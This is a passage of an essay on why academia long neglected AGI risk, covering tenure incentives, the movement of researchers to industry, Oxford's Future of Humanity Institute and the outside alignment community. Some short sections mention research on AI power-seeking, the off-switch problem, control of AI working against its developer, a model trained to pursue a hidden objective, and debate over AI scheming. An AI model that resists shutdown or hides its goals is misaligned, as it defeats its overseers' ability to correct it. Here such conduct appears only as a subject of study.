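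She would be unwise to rely on one paper anyway. Suppose she always has four under review, replacing each one that a journal accepts, and her department expects six publications. In five years she makes 40 submissions. If all of them are on standard topics, she has about a 96% chance of reaching six, compared with 21% if all of them are on off-switches. If she keeps three standard papers and one on off-switches under review, she has an 88% chance of reaching six and a 65% chance of publishing something on off-switches. The example leaves out the time it takes to learn a second subject. Even so, a tenure clock like this is a much better reason to avoid building a career on AGI than to ignore the subject completely.

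Biomedical scientists seem to pursue many safe projects and a few risky ones. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, final version 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed nearly 6.5 million abstracts and counted two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same article. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated one already in the literature, 12.4% connected two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical.

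The riskier articles received more citations. Those with a new link averaged 11.00 and those with a new chemical 12.90, compared with 8.38 for articles with only known links. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible would therefore gain from trying a new link only if its chance of success is at least 76% of a conventional project's (8.38 divided by 11.00). For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower, which would mean that taking the risk reduces a scientist's expected citations. But they had no data on projects that failed to produce a publication, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. In the invented example, the unusual topic has 40% of the standard topic's chance of acceptance, so each paper on it would need two and a half times as many citations to compensate.

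Foster and colleagues found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had made new links and introduced new chemicals more often than other authors. They suggest that scientists occasionally take the risk in the hope of an extraordinary success. That motive depends on colleagues recognising the success, and an AI researcher in 2005 had little reason to expect a prize for a theorem about off-switches.

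It is less clear that scientists have become more cautious. The shares of known links, new links and new chemicals barely changed over the 25 years, although the number of unexplored pairs for each known one rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues interpret this as scientists increasingly preferring familiar links, but most of the extra pairs may not have been worth studying. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) also reports that scientists have tended to choose topics more conservatively in recent decades.

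### How a field can change without anyone choosing

Explanations based on incentives usually assume that people notice what universities reward and adjust their work. Smaldino and McElreath show that this isn't necessary. In their simulation, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which 10% are true, and publish every positive result. Nobody cheats or tries to please a committee. The laboratories differ in effort, meaning how much care they take to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort makes a laboratory slower:

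chance of starting a study in each round = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

It also makes mistakes rarer. If power is the chance of detecting a hypothesis that is true, then:

false positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

Two hypothetical laboratories both have a power of 0.8, but the careful one has an effort of 75 and the careless one has an effort of 15. Their false positive rates are 5% and 20%. Over 1,000 rounds, the careful laboratory runs 625 studies and publishes about 78 positive results, of which 28 are wrong. The careless one runs 765 studies over the same period and publishes about 199 positive results, two and a half times as many, but 138 of them are wrong.

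After each round, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one with the most credit, with small random changes, much as a successful professor's students start their own laboratories. Average effort falls nearly to the minimum. Smaldino and McElreath then made half of all studies replications of earlier work, with a penalty for a failed replication 100 times as large as the credit for the original result. Effort fell more slowly but still fell to the minimum, because the few careless laboratories that escaped detection had the most credit.

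Their real-world evidence is weaker than the simulation. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011, studies had on average only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of improvement despite decades of advice. The simulation predicts that methods get worse, but by this measure they stayed equally bad. The simulation's result also depends on how its laboratories choose hypotheses. When Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let laboratories use theory to choose hypotheses more likely to be true, careful work recovered even without replication.

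Both models are about methods, but students also learn topics from their supervisors. If routine topics produce more papers, they could spread in the same way, without any professor deciding against AGI. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) adapted Smaldino and McElreath's simulation to examine this kind of process. Half of her 100 laboratories were conservative, with an 80% chance of success and one unit of credit for each success. The others took risks. They succeeded less often, and many never did, but each success earned them much more credit.

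To O'Connor's surprise, selection often favoured risk-takers. In one set of simulations they won as often as conservative laboratories, although their average payoff was only 0.5 a round compared with 0.8. A few risk-takers were so successful that their students took over the field. Tougher competition helped them further, because only the best laboratories then placed any students. This counts against the view that scarce jobs make academics cautious. But O'Connor points out that her model leaves out the short period in which a young researcher has to publish, which is what makes assistant professors cautious.

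Conservative laboratories tended to outcompete risk-taking ones when students couldn't inherit a risk-taker's success and each had to start a new gamble. This seems a plausible explanation for why universities did little research on AGI risk before the 2010s. A student who took up Wiener's question would have inherited little beyond the question, whereas one who joined a speech recognition group in 1985 inherited data, programs and a way to measure progress.

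O'Connor wrote the paper after a workshop at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. One of the workshop's organisers, the philosopher Adrian Currie, makes a related argument in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*. He distinguishes "cold" searches, which work methodically through ideas close to existing ones, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. Universities, he argues, reward cold searches, while research on existential risk needs hot ones. But he adds that a community of cautious people can still explore widely if they start from very different places. If so, a university could help by hiring people with more varied backgrounds, even without changing its tenure rules.

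### Why tenured professors stayed away

None of this threatens the job of someone who already has tenure, yet not many tenured AI researchers took up AGI risk. This suggests that fear for their own careers wasn't the main obstacle.

One reason is that new tenured professors have typically spent ten or fifteen years on problems that referees and committees liked, and many people who wanted to work on stranger ones have already left. Those who remain also have habits and skills to protect. A computer vision expert who starts working on off-switches for AI at 42 becomes a beginner again, competing with younger researchers. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* finds that most scientists keep to consistent research agendas over long periods. Incentives can shape researchers for years before tenure, and the effects may persist after tenure removes the pressure.

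O'Connor reports Currie's point that supervisors may also avoid risky projects to protect the students and postdoctoral researchers who work for them, and that cautious students may avoid laboratories that take risks. *Mo Putera's Shortform* quotes an interview about what happened when large language models overturned research on language processing. The computer scientist Christopher Callison-Burch found that "it helps to have tenure", while some doctoral students formed support groups and several who were already writing dissertations had to change direction.

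Experimenters depend on grants throughout their careers, but tenured philosophers and mathematicians can work with little money and no students. Almost all of them ignored AGI risk too, which is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the incentive explanation, that people avoid AGI because they fear losing their jobs. Habit may explain some of this neglect, and so may disbelief, as in Yoshua Bengio's argument with his student David Krueger.

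Established professors can also influence what other people study. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to research areas in the life sciences when a leading scientist died early. In the working paper, which covers 452 such deaths, the scientist's collaborators published far less in the area afterwards, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited and to come from newcomers to the area. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long".

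This is good evidence that eminent scientists put newcomers off, even if they don't mean to, but it applies less well to AGI. The newcomers often used outside ideas to work on the area's mainstream questions, so they were joining a field that already had journals, grants and posts. AGI risk had no such field. A critic's retirement might have made the subject easier to discuss in an AI department, but the department would probably still have advertised the vacant post in computer vision.

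### Could academics do this research at all?

Some people think academics are unable to take certain intellectual steps, which would be a worse problem than neglect. In a Facebook conversation in the late 2010s, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, asked Eliezer Yudkowsky why this seemed to be the case. His examples were Bitcoin and two theories of rational choice that he and Yudkowsky had developed outside universities.

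Yudkowsky thought the obvious bad incentives were a sufficient explanation. He said an academic who wanted to do real work would have to ignore those incentives, and would then fall behind in the major journals and get no reward or attention. He also doubted that donors could fix this by paying academics to work on AI alignment. He gave the example of a paper by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, about interrupting a learning machine without teaching it to resist. In Yudkowsky's view, Armstrong had dumbed the idea down for a mainstream audience by adding impressive mathematics and removing the warnings about what remained unsolved.

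Armstrong partly agreed, calling the mathematics "fun but ultimately pointless". But he said writing the paper had taught him how to express his ideas in models that machine learning researchers like. He said he could now design similar methods for practically any agent. He also hoped that once researchers had accepted a simple version of the problem, he could publish harder versions as extensions. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, worried that readers would learn the wrong lessons in the meantime.

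Dai himself objected that academics had produced complexity theory, public-key cryptography and much of decision theory. When someone pointed out that British intelligence had discovered public-key cryptography first, he replied that academics had found it independently about four years later, with far fewer resources. Any explanation had to account for these successes as well as the failures. Yudkowsky answered that universities had become much worse in recent decades and that things might be different with the researchers and incentives of the 1940s.

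Bensinger's reply to this is the best argument in the exchange. He argued that Turing and Good knew enough to begin serious work on alignment. If researchers of their generation had been so much better at this kind of thinking, at least one person should have worked seriously on the problem in the 1950s or 1960s. He suspected that scientists had always been bad at conceptual questions, and that AI happened to require answering them. The neglect of alignment in those decades supports his view.

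Vladimir Slepnev, another participant, proposed a more ordinary explanation, that outsiders hadn't explained their ideas well enough to persuade academics. Armstrong blamed specialisation and a lack of urgency. He thought people had found his work on probability interesting but that it didn't answer any question they were already asking. Another commenter said most scientists choose problems because they seem interesting, so alignment researchers needed impressive mathematical results that people would enjoy for their own sake.

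Dai's examples are also a biased sample, because he picked a few outsiders' ideas that he considered successful and didn't count the many that failed. People also dispute whether the two decision theories are successes. Yudkowsky's claim is hard to test because he distinguished "real" alignment problems from "fake" ones, and he could always say that an academic's result addressed a fake one.

Krueger gave a more favourable account in September 2022, after about a year as an assistant professor at Cambridge. He argued that academics will accept work on subjects they don't yet consider respectable if it meets their technical standards. He also thought these standards were useful, because other machine learning researchers can build on rigorous work and because without rigour it is much harder to tell whether anyone is making progress. One person replied that they had often heard that you "cannot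 publish" on certain subjects but had rarely found this to be true, although unfamiliar ideas took more work to explain and justify. Another replied that demanding rigour keeps people from doing speculative research, and that nobody can see this loss.

Other reports from the same period are similar. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* describes academics as increasingly open to arguments about advanced AI and more interested in technical discussion than in alarm. Its writer had also underestimated how much related work academics had already done, which gives some support to the relabelling explanation.

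Krueger had explained in an earlier post, *AI x-risk reduction*, why he chose a university. He estimated that in five years a professor could train about ten new researchers and someone in a company about three, and he thought a professor could speak more freely. He was soon supervising seven doctoral students, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. One reader doubted that training people directly was the best way to enlarge the field, since students could get general training from any doctoral programme and good research would give them more problems to work on. Another pointed out how hard it is to get a tenure-track post at a leading university. Krueger had been willing to move anywhere in the world for one, but he wrote that he would have reconsidered academia if no university in the top 100 had wanted him. His experience is therefore a poor guide for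 the many more researchers who never get such an offer.

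## Why people and computing power moved to companies

Krueger became a professor when many AI researchers were joining companies, which could offer far more money and computing power. If research on AGI requires the most advanced models and the people who know how to build them, universities may have neglected it because they had lost both. In that case, changing what journals and tenure committees reward would do little to help.

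### Who builds the leading models

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of notable AI models, which it chooses by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts. Stanford HAI counted 95 models on this list for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and collaborations between companies and universities produced five. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's index found that universities had released most notable models until 2014. From 2014 to 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, produced 26 each.

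The main reason is cost. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) described the leading companies as those whose models need tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing to train. By 2025 the most expensive models cost hundreds of millions. A single $20 million training run would have used up the entire budget of the NSF's programme on safe learning systems.

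Academics can instead study models that companies have built, but often only from the outside. Developers released 45 of the 95 models through an API, a service that takes a user's input and returns the model's output. A researcher can use an API to test whether a model lies. To find out what happens inside the model when it lies, she needs its weights, the numbers that the developer set during training, and an API doesn't provide them. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the training with one thing changed.

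But the second most common way to release a model in 2025 was to publish its weights for anyone to use. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability may suit academics particularly well, because it doesn't require the largest models and leads to publishable papers. That may be one reason it is the most common topic among safety papers at the big machine learning conferences.

### Pay and departures from universities

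The best data on the movement of people come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). It followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by matching academic publications to US payroll records, using each researcher's name, employer and location. People counted as AI researchers if the field they had published in most was AI or a close neighbour, such as data science. Studies based only on publications lose track of people who stop publishing, as many do when they join a company, but payroll records can still show where they work.

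The share of these researchers working in "industry" rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Akcigit and colleagues count every employer other than a university as industry, so the figure includes people at hospitals and charities. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

The pay gap between academia and industry grew most at the top. In 2001, the threshold for the best-paid 1% was $301,000 a year for academics and $595,000 for industry researchers, both in 2015 dollars. By 2021, it was $392,000 for academics and $1.94 million for industry researchers. This gap of about $1.5 million a year is as much as the NSF's largest safety grant for an entire project. The true gap is probably larger, because the payroll data leave out unexercised share options and capital gains.

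Few researchers could expect to earn that much, but average pay was also much higher in industry than in universities. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. Average academic pay fell by 22% after inflation from 2001 to 2021, though probably more because the data included a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers than because professors' salaries were cut.

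The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At 6.6% a year, about half of a group would leave within ten years if nobody returned. The data include doctoral students who have published a paper and earn a wage from their university, so many of these departures must be students graduating and taking their first job. After 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind modern language models, all the growth in young researchers' moves to industry came from moves to large, long-established firms rather than start-ups.

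Researchers who moved from universities to industry published much less afterwards. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with people of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Three years later, those in industry were publishing 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group. They were also getting over six times as many patents, though from a low starting point, and earning 63% more. The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. But some people may have chosen a company because they were tired of writing papers, so the new job may not have caused the whole decline.

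Some professors work for a company without leaving their university. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind used to let established academics keep university posts at least part-time, and that professors disagree about whether this has become less common. These part-time posts matter because professors who keep them can still train doctoral students.

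Few universities could afford to match company salaries. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* argues against competing for stars on pay and suggests that universities rethink how they organise and lead AI research instead.

### Where new PhDs go

Stanford HAI argues that recent figures on new graduates challenge the idea of a brain drain. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, while the number who went to companies barely changed, from 280 to 288. But companies still drew about 65% of those who took a job in academia, government or industry in 2024, down from 77% in 2022. In 2010, almost equal numbers had gone to universities (72) and companies (76).

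The number of graduates going to industry stayed flat and their share fell, but Stanford HAI's summary wrongly says the share was flat. It also wrongly attributes all of the growth to academia, which accounted for 66 of the 80 additional graduates. Academic jobs include temporary research posts, so some of the 145 will probably join companies a few years later.

The increase may already be over. The figures come from the Computing Research Association (CRA)'s yearly survey of computing departments, which now has results for 2025. Among new computing PhDs from American universities, the share going to academia fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025, and the share going to companies rose from 54.8% to 61.4%. These results cover all of computing, so AI graduates may have behaved differently, and departments didn't know what had become of more than a quarter of their 2025 graduates. But the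 results are a good reason not to treat two years of growth as a lasting return to universities.

### What universities and companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When a paper had authors at several institutions, the study divided credit in proportion to the number of authors at each.

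| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Papers on misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Papers on medical settings | 53 | 9 |
| Papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Papers on copyright | 3 | 2 |

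The universities published more than twice as many papers, but the companies' papers were much more influential. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations than any of the six universities. Six universities are a small part of academia, so this doesn't mean that companies do most of the world's safety research. "Safety and reliability" is also a broad category here that includes work on bias and privacy.

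Universities lost their lead in building AI models, but they still wrote 68% of all AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% for companies. Companies on their own produced only 6 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 19 in 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

Universities and companies both paid little attention to the harms of AI products already in use. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, and found them in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The search will have missed some relevant papers, since it relied on words such as "hospital" and "clinician" to find medical ones, for example. But companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left research on bias almost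 entirely to universities, and these differences are too large to be just an effect of the search terms.

Strauss and colleagues think researchers pay too much attention to speculative dangers, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that academics ignore AGI. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that they think spread through the companies and eventually reached universities. They test neither cause. The order of events is also debatable, since Bostrom was writing about superintelligence at Oxford before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But if they are right about recent years, the move to companies brought more research on the dangers of autonomous AI, while researchers neglected everyday harms.

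### How commercial aims and secrecy shape research

Delaney and colleagues sorted by topic 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving how models learn from human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety tests. Only three were about AI systems' tendency to seek power, and one about models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or about controlling a system that may be working against its developer.

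Companies can gain from safety research if it improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulation or makes their products more useful. Learning from human feedback does all three. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so a company would pay for it even if it had no interest in safety. Research on power-seeking has a much weaker business case. Most of the danger is in the future, so customers won't notice any progress. The tendencies that worry safety researchers also make some products valuable. A system that manages a supply chain, for example, is valuable because it makes complex plans and persistently pursues its goals.

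Interpretability fits this account less well, because its commercial benefits are indirect and most customers will never see it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than profit does. They also predicted that companies would have little reason to do more work on models deliberately made to misbehave. But in March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then asked teams of researchers to discover it.

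Academics who don't have to sell a product left some of the same gaps. The tracker of conference papers, which covers both universities and companies, also lists very few on control or on deliberately misbehaving models. Commercial aims therefore explain at most part of why so few people studied these topics. Both topics were fairly new, and university researchers may also have followed the companies' lead.

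Counts of published papers leave out the research that companies keep private. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons companies may not publish safety research. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and so help a competitor or a foreign government. Research on resisting attacks could help attackers. Sometimes nobody wants to take the time to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite journalists who reported that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons. Its growing focus on products could also explain the fall. Either way, academics can't check or build on results they never see, and they may spend a grant rediscovering something a company already knows.

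### Neglect that a lack of resources can't explain

Hardly anyone at universities studied AGI risk, even before universities lost researchers and their lead in computing to companies. In 2001, just over half of American AI researchers worked at universities, and universities released most notable models until 2014, so they had the staff and, by the standards of the time, the computers to study the subject.

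Even after 2015, the shortage of computing power can't explain why so few people worked on theory, such as the off-switch problem. It also can't explain the lack of research in economics, since Charles Jones needed only a textbook method to study extinction, and Jakub Growiec's difficulty was finding a journal to publish his work.

Some governance research, such as modeling a race to build AGI, doesn't require a graphics processor. But to find out how a chatbot influences millions of users over several months, a researcher needs records of their conversations. Companies hold those records, so more computing power wouldn't solve the problem. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to give approved researchers access to them, with privacy protections and some legal protection for both sides.

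A lack of resources explains much better why academics do few experiments on the most advanced models. A university can't train a leading model twice to see whether a change in training makes it deceptive, and it can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. These experiments have become more important as AI has improved, so the gap between what universities and companies can study has probably grown. This is true even though universities now publish far more safety papers than they did in 2020.

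The movement of people to companies may also have left university departments with a larger share of AGI sceptics, which the spending figures don't show. OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AGI, so they presumably attracted researchers who already took it seriously. But well-paid safety jobs at companies also give doctoral students a reason to write papers on safety before they graduate. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Akcigit and colleagues' data link researchers' papers to their later jobs, so someone with access to them could check whether the people who left were unusually interested in AGI.

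## Institutes at the edge of universities and research outside them

In 2010, someone who wanted to study AGI risk without joining a company could look for a job at an unusual university institute or a charity. Donors paid for most of this work, so ordinary grant panels, journals and tenure committees had less influence over it.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift it had ever received. Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy, made his case to the university's fundraisers, and a small part of the money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). The first grant was for three years, and the university placed the institute in its Faculty of Philosophy.

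FHI's researchers didn't have to teach, and over time Bostrom put less pressure on them to publish in journals. But they had little job security. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from 2006 until it closed, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it hired people for two or three years and offered only about 30% of them an extension. Short contracts usually make academics cautious, but at FHI the people deciding on extensions wanted original ideas. This suggests that what researchers have to do to keep a job matters more than how secure the job is, although people who accepted these terms were probably already unusually keen on the subject.

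In its early years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and it needed ordinary academic funding. The European Union funded its first big project, a study of the ethics of human enhancement, and the insurer Amlin later paid £0.9 million for research on catastrophe models in insurance. Sandberg says staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to bring in money, and felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. AI became a main subject only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

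That chapter became *Superintelligence*, and the book's success brought in much more money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, the largest donation the philosophy faculty had ever received. Just before the pandemic, FHI had grown to about 40 staff, most of whom weren't philosophers.

In 2020 the faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and raising money, and as a result much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. FHI's largest team, which studied how to govern AI, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Yet the faculty had listed FHI among its "major research centres" in its submission to REF 2021, Britain's national assessment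 of university research.

### The two sides of the dispute

FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. One administrator counted the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 a donor offered to pay to expand FHI's Covid forecasts, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI wanted to hire outside software engineers. Sandberg adds that FHI could hardly ever hire senior people from outside philosophy. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

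The university has said very little. According to Bostrom, it told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Publicly, it has said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research. Chris Timpson, who became faculty chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough. So the detailed case against FHI comes mostly from its own former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thinks set FHI back by about a year. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, and staff say this went down badly.

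Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes him comparing Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email from 1996 in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. It later told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email can't have started the dispute, because the hiring freeze was already more than two years old when he published it.

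Neither side gave disbelief in AGI as the philosophers' reason for closing FHI, though one Oxford academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers didn't think much of its work. The same faculty housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional way and outlasted FHI. Four months after closing FHI, Oxford announced a new AI lab in the philosophy faculty for "big-picture thinking". The faculty therefore seems to have objected more to how FHI operated than to its subject. This obstacle differs from the ones in the incentive explanation, since by 2018 FHI had money, fame and plenty of applicants.

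### A computer scientist's centre at Berkeley

FHI was the only institute of its kind when it opened, but others followed. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began in 2012, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director. In 2016 Stuart Russell, already a tenured professor, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where his students could take ordinary doctorates in computer science.

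The centre's approach also suited the discipline. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Russell and three Berkeley colleagues modelled the off-switch problem as a small game between a robot and its owner, in which the robot doesn't know whether an action would help or harm the owner. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the owner allows the action only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the robot does best by letting its owner decide whether to switch it off.

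The result depends on the robot being uncertain about what its owner wants and on the owner judging well. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for its owner's decision, and a confused owner may switch it off at the wrong time. These are serious limitations, but any referee who knows some game theory can find them. It was not obvious who could referee FHI's broader questions, such as how humanity should prepare for superintelligence.

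### A separate research system

Most of the community outside universities grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and a series of websites. In November 2006 FHI helped start the group blog Overcoming Bias, which later became Robin Hanson's personal blog. The online forum LessWrong grew out of the group blog, and many alignment researchers now publish on LessWrong first. The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research run experiments, and METR tests leading models for dangerous abilities. New researchers can train on short programmes such as MATS and ARENA instead of taking a doctorate.

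| What a researcher needs | In universities | In the outside community |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A doctorate | Short programmes with a mentor |
| Review | Anonymous specialist referees | Comments on forums and from colleagues |
| Funding | Mostly competitive grants | Mostly donors close to effective altruism |
| Reputation | Papers, citations and posts | Respected online writing and personal recommendations |

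Anyone can post on LessWrong, so this system is in some ways easier to enter than a university, but it has its own gatekeepers. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must win "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Hiring works much as it did in universities in the 1920s. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet".

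Academics also kept their distance from people working on AI risk outside universities. David Krueger says that until quite recently, most academics considered people who worried about existential risk from AI "very fringe". Some academics who looked at LessWrong found confident claims with little support, such as the idea that AI systems will be rational agents, and concluded that its users knew too little to see their own mistakes.

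People in the community often had no wish to join academic debates either. In a 2023 post quoted in Transformer, Krueger listed the reasons they gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The incentive explanation is mainly about why academics avoid the subject, but these answers show that some people who had chosen to work on it had their own reasons for not publishing in academic venues.

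This had drawbacks for both groups. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. FHI's staff tried to avoid the problem. They began attending AI conferences regularly and publishing there when AI researchers doubted that safety research was real science.

### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety also developed largely apart from AI ethics, which drew on existing university subjects such as applied ethics and the social study of technology. Many ethics researchers thought talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. Some engineers found calls for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a system.

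Roytburg and Miller built their co-authorship network from 6,442 safety and ethics papers, scoring each paper by the share of matching keywords that came from their safety list. They used these scores to classify the authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and kept the 4,564 with at least two papers. In their main result, 83.1% of co-author links joined two people on the same side. If two groups of similar size collaborated at random, the figure would be about half.

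However, they had classed 51% of these authors as mixed. Their figures for safety authors (73.5%), ethics authors (68.2%) and the whole network (83.1%) fit together exactly if there are only two groups. They therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each one to safety or ethics. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields, so the 83.1% is not a reliable measure of how divided the whole network is.

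Another of Roytburg and Miller's results shows a smaller gap. Of all pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five links of each other, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if they assigned the labels at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Among pairs of safety researchers, the figure was 23.6%.

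Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few researchers having many co-authors and has little to do with safety and ethics.

So the study is good evidence that specialists in safety and ethics seldom write papers together, but weaker evidence that the two communities are isolated from each other. It also provides little evidence about AGI risk in particular, because its definition of safety includes topics such as robustness and its data come only from conferences. The network excludes people who wrote only for LessWrong, who may have had much weaker ties to AI ethics.

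### Speed, freedom and weak outside checking

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in AI is like three years elsewhere. A warning about a new model is much less useful if it appears after the developer has replaced the model. Some researchers also expect AGI so soon that they don't want to spend months writing papers.

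The freedom to ignore journals led to some useful research. Ough points out that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who helped create the method of training language models from human feedback, had both spent time at FHI. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars wrote a test of truthfulness that major developers still use. These people might have done equally good work elsewhere. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, thinks much of the institute's research was low quality and may even have harmed people's understanding of global risks.

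Avoiding peer review is less of a loss than it may seem, because conference referees rarely repeat an experiment and their decisions depend heavily on luck. Commenters in a long LessWrong discussion can examine an argument more closely than three hurried referees. But many commenters share the writer's assumptions, and they can't comment on work they never see. In 2019 FHI's staff listed things that might end the institute. One suggestion, that too much of its research stayed in private Google documents, received ten votes, while the most popular received fifteen.

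*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticises research on scheming by AI systems, comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Several teams reported that their animals could form sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, then studied videotapes of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim often copied signs his teachers had just made. The researchers had wanted to find language and had read too much into what they saw.

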